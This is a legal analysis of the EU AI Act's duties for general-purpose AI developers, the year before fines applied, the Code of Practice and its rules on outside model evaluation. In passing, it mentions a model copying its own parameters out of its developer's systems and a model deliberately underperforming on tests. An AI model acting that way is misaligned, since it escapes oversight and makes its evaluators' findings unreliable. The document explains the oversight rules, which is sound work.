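# The EU AI Act's year without fines for general-purpose AI, and developers' use of outside model evaluators

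## Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, but Chapter V concerns the companies that develop the large models underneath many AI products. Those companies have had duties under the chapter since 2 August 2025. Only the European Commission enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and it gained the power to investigate and fine the companies on 2 August 2026. For the twelve months in between, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not punish a breach.

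Whether the year without fines changed developers' behavior, especially in letting outside evaluators test their models, depends first on what the law required and when.

### Which models the law covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, of 18 July 2025, give an indicative threshold. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computing needed to train a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large body of data. A model below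 the threshold can still qualify if it is broadly capable, while a speech-transcription model trained with ten times the threshold amount of computing does not qualify if transcribing is all it does well.

The provider of such a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the company is based outside the EU or offers the model for free. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

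A smaller group of models carries extra duties because of "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either a model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official copy, places a model in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

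The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. A notification can therefore be due before the model is finished. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. It includes computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards, but not computing used for evaluations or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

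A provider can argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still set the threshold at 10^25. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and their providers must then either accept the extra duties or argue that they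 should be exempt.

### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
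- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the Act, adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave);
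- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission reads the incident duty broadly to include serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

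Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it. Going by its wording, a developer could have met the duty using only its own staff. The explicit requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### The timetable in Articles 111 and 113

The dates come mainly from *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Chapter V applies from 2 August 2025. So does the chapter on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models.

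The Commission's powers to investigate also start in August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let it request information, evaluate a model itself, and request corrective measures up to recalling a model from the market. These articles are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions to the Act's general start date, so the Commission could neither open investigations nor impose fines before then.

Article 52 took effect with the rest of Chapter V on 2 August 2025. It let the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk, and accept or reject a provider's arguments against that label. The provider of a designated model came under the Article 55 duties at once, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

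The European Commission stated in its guidelines that its lack of enforcement powers in the first year did "not put into question the applicability of the obligations". Developers that had already trained a model with systemic risk for later release, or were training or planning one, had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the obligations took effect. From 2 August 2026 the Commission would use fines against providers "not fully compliant on that date". Read literally, this suggests that a developer that fell short in autumn 2025 but complied by July 2026 faced little risk of a fine. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

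Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance.

This extension may cover more models than it seems to. The Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and treats anything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. It also applies the 2027 deadline to an older model's whole life. On that reading, a developer could release an improved version under a new name in the winter of 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply, provided an earlier product of the same pre-training run was already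 on sale in the EU. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably show whether the duties applied to it during the year without fines.

Legislators set the early start because general-purpose models were advancing and spreading rapidly, according to recital 179 of the Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, a news report from August 2025, describes the extension for older models as time for suppliers to adapt. The year's delay in enforcement is harder to tie to a declared purpose, since it follows from the Act's general date. The Commission's explanations are practical. In the guidelines, it accepted that developers might need time to adapt their procedures. It also wrote that the field of external model evaluators was still developing, that their methods might at first be inconsistent, and that it planned to take this into account when enforcing.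 In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it reported that the AI Office had built up the structures and skills it would need to use its powers. The Commission's explanations describe good uses of the year, but they are not evidence of what Parliament and the Council intended when they agreed the dates.

### What the 2026 amendments moved

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, or as safety components in regulated products.

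In the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* preserves, the rules for sensitive uses would have applied from August 2026 and those for regulated products from August 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators explained in a recital that technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up national authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.

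None of this affected general-purpose models. The amendments change other parts of Article 113 but not the point on Chapter V, and they add a paragraph to Article 111 without changing the August 2027 deadline. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also concludes that the regulation neither suspends nor delays the duties on these models. The new regulation does give the AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine, but these are separate from the powers discussed here. They apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not to the models underneath.

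The Commission can no longer give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The amendments removed that option on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 state duties in broad terms. A developer told to evaluate its model with methods "reflecting the state of the art" learns little about which tests to run, or how many. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill in that detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a process open to many interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties applied. If the experts had not finished by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules.

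The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to any provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk. It is the chapter that deals with outside evaluation.

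Signing the code of practice is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but they are not legally presumed to comply. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

### Anticipatory compliance

Anticipatory compliance means following a rule before anyone can enforce it. The term can cover two quite different situations, and people also misapply it to a third.

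Recital 178 of the Act encourages companies to comply with the rules for high-risk systems before they apply. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* prints it under the heading "Voluntary compliance during transitional period". The European Commission did something similar with the AI Pact, which its *AI Act* page says invites companies to "comply with the key obligations" of the law. Companies that prepared early took the risk that the deadline would change. The August 2026 date for high-risk systems was postponed by sixteen months or more, and a competitor that had waited would have broken no law.

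Compliance was mandatory for the developer of a new general-purpose model during the year without fines. Its duties already applied, so waiting to comply was a breach, even if it had no immediate consequences. The developer could expect enforcement later.

The Act allows providers of models without systemic risk to take on the commitments written for models that have it. A small developer may do so out of prudence or to reassure its customers, but this is not early compliance, because no rule requires it.

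When a developer hires an outside laboratory to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the test's legal status depends on the model's risk and when it reached the EU market. If the model has systemic risk and first reached that market in October 2025, the test helps to meet a binding duty. If such a model was already on sale in March 2025, the developer is testing early, because its deadline is August 2027. If the model is too weak to pose systemic risk, the developer has no duty to test for it.

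Even the October model is a slightly awkward example, because Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, but any requirement to use an outside laboratory comes from the Code. A signatory that hires one is carrying out a legal duty by a method it chose to accept, while a company outside the Code could try to satisfy the Commission some other way. The legal position establishes only what a developer was required to do, and the same developer might have hired the same laboratory with no EU law in place.

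## What signing the Code of Practice does in law

Signing the Code brings a company some practical advantages in how the Commission supervises it. It does not give the company a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, though people often say it does. Such a presumption would put the burden of proof on the Commission if it later doubted that a developer had tested a model properly.

### The presumption belongs to standards

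The presumption of conformity comes from EU product law. Laws on toys or machinery set general safety requirements, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to spell them out in technical standards, called harmonised standards. A manufacturer that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. An authority can still act against the product, but it must show that the product breaks the law despite meeting the standard.

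Article 40 of the AI Act extends this arrangement to general-purpose models, but Article 53(4) treats codes and standards differently. In the European Commission's official copy, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with their Article 53 duties "until a harmonised standard is published". Under the next sentence, only compliance with harmonised standards gives providers a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the same wording for the extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

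Even a standard would give a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". A developer that met a cybersecurity standard, for example, would still have to show in some other way that it had evaluated its model. The Act does not make clear whether a standard on one duty would end a provider's right to rely on the Code for the others. Under recital 117, the AI Office should also find a standard suitable before that standard gives any presumption.

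The Code describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance and acknowledges that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, which is consistent with the Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission called a code "a temporary tool" and contrasted it with harmonised standards, which do grant a presumption of conformity.

The European Parliament and Council have since taken the same position, writing in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and cannot create a rule by itself, but this one matches the operative wording of Article 53(4), so a signatory that claimed the presumption in court would have little to support the claim.

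The presumption of conformity was probably not available to any developer of a general-purpose model in late 2026. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on codes only until a harmonised standard is published. Recital 41 still describes providers as relying on codes, which suggests that no such standard existed in July. The amending law orders the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but for high-risk systems, not for the models that Chapter V covers. If the Commission requested a standard for these models and the standards bodies failed to deliver it, the Commission could write "common specifications" itself under Article 41, and these would carry the same presumption.

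### Adequacy and general validity

The Commission lets providers rely on a code only after an official assessment finds it adequate. Under the original Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the positive finding to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The Commission concluded that the Code's twelve commitments covered these duties, citing, among other things, its sections on documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It also noted that the Board would issue its own assessment. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*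 dates the Board's endorsement to the same day as the positive finding.

This assessment concerns the text of the Code. It means that the commitments address the duties in the Act if a company carries them out. It doesn't show that any particular company has carried them out, so a developer cannot present it as clearance for a model.

The finding can also be revised, because the Commission and the Board must keep checking whether the Code achieves its objectives. Holistic AI's *Article 56* reproduces the article as amended in 2026, which still allows the Commission to impose common rules if the AI Office deems a code inadequate. Those rules would apply to every provider, including those that had not signed a code. Under the amendments, the Commission alone assesses adequacy, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", so the member states, which sit on the Board, now advise on the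 assessment instead of making it jointly with the Commission.

The original article let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts after putting a draft to a committee of member states. This separate, more formal step would have given the code "a general validity within the Union". The Act did not specify what that would have meant for companies that hadn't signed. Approval would not have created a presumption of conformity, since Article 53(4) reserved that for standards.

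In 2025, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge predicted that the European Commission would adopt such an act, but it apparently never did. The Commission's page on the Code records only that the Commission and the Board confirmed the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool".

Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code only through an implementing act. Legislators removed that power in 2026 but left the word "approved" in Article 53(4), which requires providers who neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a standard to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. The article could therefore be read strictly to mean that companies following a code that was assessed as adequate but not approved had to prove their compliance like everyone else. Recital 41 supports the opposite reading, because it states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as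 adequate".

### Three ways to show compliance

A developer can follow the Code, meet a harmonised standard once there is one, or convince the Commission by other adequate means.

| | The Code | A harmonised standard | Other adequate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The provider shows that it carries out the Code's commitments. The Commission can still find that it breached the Act. | The provider shows that it meets the standard. The Commission must then prove a breach of any duty the standard covers. | The provider shows what it does and argues that this satisfies the Act. The Commission assesses the argument. |
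| What the AI Office is likely to ask for | The information due under the Code, with fewer further requests | Probably evidence that the provider meets the standard; the guidelines give no details | A report on the provider's measures, an explanation of why they are enough, and probably more requests for information and model access |
| If the provider falls short | It can no longer point to the Code for that duty and must show compliance another way. The Commission can fine it if it breached the Act. | It loses the presumption for the duties affected and must show compliance another way. The Commission can fine it if it breached the Act. | The Commission can request corrective measures, and can fine the provider if it breached the Act. |
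| Position in late 2026 | Available | Apparently none published | Available |

Breaking a promise in the Code is not itself punishable. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, mishandles a request for information, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or denies the Commission access to a model.

A signatory might commit to using outside evaluators and then test a model only with its own staff. To fine it for inadequate testing, the Commission would have to find that the testing fell short of Article 55, which does not specify who must test. The broken commitment would be evidence against the company, perhaps strong evidence, because the Commission has accepted the Code as a description of adequate compliance. But the company could still argue that its internal tests were good enough.

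A signatory may also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on it. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so a company that signed in July 2025 has not agreed in advance to the requirements of later versions.

### What a developer gains by signing

The main benefit of signing is narrower supervision. The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that, for providers that adhere to the Code, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence. An official checking a signatory's work on systemic risk can start from the commitments the company has already accepted. Without the Code, the official and the company would first have to agree on what Article 55's broad wording requires for that model.

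To adhere to the code, a company must carry out the commitments in it as well as sign it. The Commission monitors whether signatories do so, but it promised them some patience in the first year if they could not carry out everything at once.

The Commission expects a company that does not sign the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them, and these requests can continue for as long as the model is in use. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office will know less about how such a company works and will typically need more detail, including about changes to the model after release.

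Part of this difference is in who starts the exchange. Signatories also have to be open about their measures, so some of the extra requests to other companies would only collect information that signatories provide without being asked. This doesn't explain the requests for model access as well. Under those requests, the AI Office, or experts working for it, may test the model directly, and a developer may care much more about that than about paperwork.

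A developer gets the benefits of signing only for the chapters it signs. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the European Commission requires it to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. xAI can rely on the Code for its duties on systemic risk, including model evaluation, as a full signatory can.

### The effect on a fine

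Signing can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101(1) requires the European Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount. The Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine, or by how much. Under its guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. The guidelines refer to commitments that a provider has implemented, whereas the Act refers to commitments made.

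The difference would matter to a company that signed the Code and did little to follow it. Under the guidelines, it would get no reduction in its fine. The Act still requires the Commission to consider the company's commitments, but does not rule out a higher fine for failing to keep them. A company that carried out most of the Code and failed on one point would have a much better case for leniency.

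Companies that have not signed the Code can also make commitments that the Commission takes into account when it sets a fine. Article 101(1) covers commitments under Article 93(3), which a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer during talks with the Commission about reducing that risk. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so it could weigh a company's commitments differently from the Commission.

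### Whether the Code is a presumption in practice

Some lawyers argue that these advantages amount in practice to a presumption, and that the Code is less voluntary than it looks. The Commission, which alone enforces Chapter V, has found that the Code covers the duties and has announced that it will mainly check whether signatories follow it. A signatory that does so can reasonably expect few further questions, which is much of what a presumption would give it. The rules on fines strengthen this expectation, because the Commission must find intent or negligence before it can impose one. A developer that faithfully followed a Code the Commission had declared adequate could argue that it had been neither reckless nor careless.

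The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the Code voluntary but warns that providers who reject it may face "heightened scrutiny". A company that refuses to sign also has to compare its practices with the Code in a gap analysis and justify each significant departure, and at some point signing may be less work.

The legal text supports only part of this argument. The Act itself requires companies that have not signed the Code to demonstrate their compliance, so this burden is not a punishment the Commission invented. These companies can choose their own methods, and the gap analysis is only an example of how to explain them. Meta did not breach the Act by refusing to sign.

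The claim about a presumption is weaker still, because the signatory's advantage rests largely on the Commission's enforcement policy. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, whereas a presumption in the Act would bind it until legislators changed the law. A focus on adherence to the Code also doesn't rule out other checks. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint alleging that its provider infringed the Act, and the complaint would be admissible even if the provider followed the Code. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious systemic risk without first finding the developer negligent.

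In routine supervision, a signatory that keeps its commitments may notice little difference between the Code and a presumption of conformity. The difference would matter in a dispute, for instance if a developer ran every test in the Code but the tests missed a dangerous capability in its model. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, it would be presumed to have complied, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise. Under the Code, its test results would be good evidence, but the Commission could weigh them against everything else it knew about the model.

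The Code can pressure even companies that never sign it to hire outside evaluators. A developer that refuses to sign, tests its models entirely in-house and then compares its practices with the Code will have to explain why it didn't need the independent evaluators that signatories have agreed to use. The AI Office may respond by asking to test the model itself.

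## What the Code requires by way of outside evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires model evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do them. Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing. The Act therefore allows outside testing but does not require it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits companies that sign it to having independent evaluators test a model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies. Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators access to the model after release.

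### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". A signatory must do some of the testing itself and, unless it qualifies for an exemption, must also use outside evaluators.

The outside evaluation requirement is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the EU market. It does not cover the lighter checks, often automated, that the signatory runs during development. The signatory must repeat the full assessment if a serious incident, new tools that make the model more capable, or anything else materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It must also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It can reuse any parts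 of the earlier assessment that still hold, so a repeat doesn't always require new outside tests.

Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The requirement for outside evaluation applies to each risk separately. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks, so a developer could need several evaluators for one release.

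An evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models. It also needs suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it will see. The Code does not set up a certification scheme, so the signatory decides whether a candidate qualifies and explains its choice to the AI Office.

Outside tests must meet the same scientific standards as internal ones. The results must be reproducible, accurate in the test setting and informative about how the model behaves in other settings. Testers must also use at least state-of-the-art "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Developers therefore have to give evaluators enough access to meet these standards. An evaluator who only sees a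 model refuse dangerous requests cannot tell what it would do for an attacker who had removed its safeguards.

A developer that has signed the Code must take an outside evaluator's findings into account, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. It can release a model over the evaluator's objections if it can justify that decision.

### Access, information and time

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must give the people who test its models, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. They should receive:

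- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results;
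- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, including help to fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

The only number in the list is "at least 20 business days", which the Code gives as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a strict minimum. A developer that allowed ten days to repeat an established test could still argue that it had followed the Code, but its case would be weaker if the evaluator had to build a new test.

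*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls the 20 days a requirement, which overstates the Code's text. It also reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests.

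The Code also bars the developer from storing or analysing inputs and outputs from the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Evaluators who could read or alter an unreleased model's parameters may have to pass background checks, to protect the model.

### Three proposed levels of access

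The Code does not specify how much access is adequate for a given model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give developers, evaluators and regulators a common vocabulary. They matched each level to a term in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
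|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and can train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
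| AL3 | White-box: evaluators have full access to the model's internal calculations and can change how further training works | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also gives them more information that could leak. For example, an outsider can sometimes work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators work through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or by having them test on site.

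The researchers matched the levels to the terms using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Their interpretation fits the Code's glossary reasonably well. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research beyond best practice. But it does not tie either term to a type of access or a class of model.

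AL1 also looks too low for many of the assessments that Appendix 3.5 covers. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation in those assessments and lists fine-tuning (further training of the model) as one technique. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning as grey-box access. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that offered only black-box access to a new flagship model would therefore need to explain why that access was sufficient. The case for AL3 is less clear, because the Code lists internal calculations among the things evaluators should see only "as appropriate".

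### Who counts as independent

The glossary defines an "independent external" party as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The party must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, which contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies help ensure.

A paid contractor probably qualifies under this definition. It excludes financial dependence, which is not the same as payment, and the mention of contractual safeguards suggests that the drafters expected evaluators to have contracts with developers. Receiving free computing power and engineering help cannot by itself disqualify an evaluator, because the Code requires the developer to provide both.

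A testing company that earns most of its income from one developer would be much harder to fit into the definition. The Code sets no percentage limit on income from a single client. The question could come up often, because only a few companies develop models with systemic risk. An evaluator that specialises in such models may have so few possible clients that losing any of them would hurt its business. Even if it is free to write what it likes, it might hesitate to upset a developer whose next contract it needs.

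A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can more easily show financial independence if the state pays for its work. The definition covers any "natural or legal person". An institute inside a ministry may have no legal personality of its own, but the state it belongs to does. The definition does not exclude public bodies or bodies outside the EU. The institute would still need the right expertise for each risk it tested.

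The Code does not define "associates" precisely enough to settle whether a non-profit evaluator qualifies if it takes no money from a developer but relies on a donor who owns shares in that developer. On the wording alone, even a rival developer could qualify if it had no financial ties to the signatory and agreed to protect the signatory's secrets.

### The two exemptions

A signatory can release a model without outside evaluation if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", or if the signatory tried to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

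To use the first exemption, the developer compares its model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well, but for another company's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

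The new model must then pass three checks:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks (standard tests), apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

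The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. The exemption, like the duty, applies to each risk separately. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to do all the work it skipped.

Under the rule on older models, a model can serve as the standard of safety even if no outsider ever tested it. This was a practical choice in July 2025, since no model had yet gone through an assessment under the Code. If the older model was riskier than its developer believed, the damage is limited because the new model can add little to a risk that is already on the market. The exemption has become less useful for leading models as they have moved further beyond those of mid-2025, but it remains useful for models that have passed the 10^25 threshold and are well behind the leaders.

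Small gains in capability could also add up, because a model that qualifies as similarly safe could arguably serve as the reference for a slightly more capable successor, and that successor for the next. Each model must still go through the rest of the risk assessment, and its developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report. The Code does not expressly prevent such a chain, but it requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office could object on that ground.

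The second exemption covers developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified any evaluators they identified. They can then release the model, but when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, they must allow for the extra uncertainty from having no outside tests.

The Code does not address the case of a developer that finds qualified evaluators but offers them poor terms. If three laboratories applied and all withdrew on learning they would have four days and no access to the version of the model without safeguards, the developer would meet the exemption's condition of having failed to appoint an evaluator. But the Code also requires the developer to offer adequate time and access, so the AI Office would have good reason to refuse the exemption. Smaller companies that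 struggle to find or pay evaluators can ask the AI Office for support.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, deals with models already on the market. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and can be more selective about who gets the version with the fewest safeguards than about who gets the one on sale.

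After release, the developer only has to give outside evaluators access, and they decide what to study, whereas before release it must make sure that the tests take place. The post-release measure also exempts similarly safe or safer models, but it does not exempt a developer that looked for evaluators and failed to find any.

Developers may not sue evaluators who work under Measure 3.5, cut off their access or retaliate in any other legal or technical way for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days from the day the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary,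 for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

Appendix 3.5 contains no such deadline for tests before release. Evaluators who test an unreleased model depend more on their contract's publication terms, and a strict confidentiality clause could keep their findings from the public for much longer than six weeks.

### What the AI Office learns

The developer must explain its use of outside evaluators in the Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must state whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the access and resources the evaluators received. The developer can instead have the evaluators send this description directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder to present a rushed test as thorough.

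Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The developer must also explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show which exemption applied and how it met the conditions. For a similarly safe or safer model, Measure 7.3 requires the developer to justify its choice of reference model and the comparison.

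The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it need not name the outside evaluators or mention whether there were any. No summary is necessary for similarly safe or safer models. A lack of published outside tests is therefore weak evidence that a signatory broke its commitments, because the AI Office may have received an unpublished report.

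For security, Appendix 4.5 of the Code provides for independent outside reviews of a developer's defences against theft and sabotage, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a strong security team can therefore decide it doesn't need them. If it commissions a review, any available report belongs in the Model Report, subject to the same confidentiality protection.

### Two releases on the calendar

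Suppose a signatory plans to release a new flagship model on Monday 2 March 2026 and has not yet found an evaluator. It opens a public call on 5 January and closes it 20 business days later, on 30 January. The chosen evaluator starts on 2 February and tests the model for 20 business days, until 27 February. The call and the testing together take eight weeks, ignoring public holidays.

This schedule leaves no time to compare applicants, negotiate a contract, run background checks or study the results. If the evaluator finds on 25 February that the model can help build a biological weapon, the developer will have to either delay or decide in a hurry.

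A well-prepared developer could lose much less time by running the call while the model was still in training. It would not need a call at all if it already had an agreement with a qualified evaluator, since a public call is only one example of how to search. That leaves about four weeks in which the evaluator needs a nearly finished model. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the developer may keep changing the model during those weeks, so the version it releases could differ from the one the evaluator tested.

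The Model Report is due on 2 March. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report then and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, by 23 March. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the evaluators' input affected the decision. It does not have to include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office might not read them until three weeks after the public started using the model.

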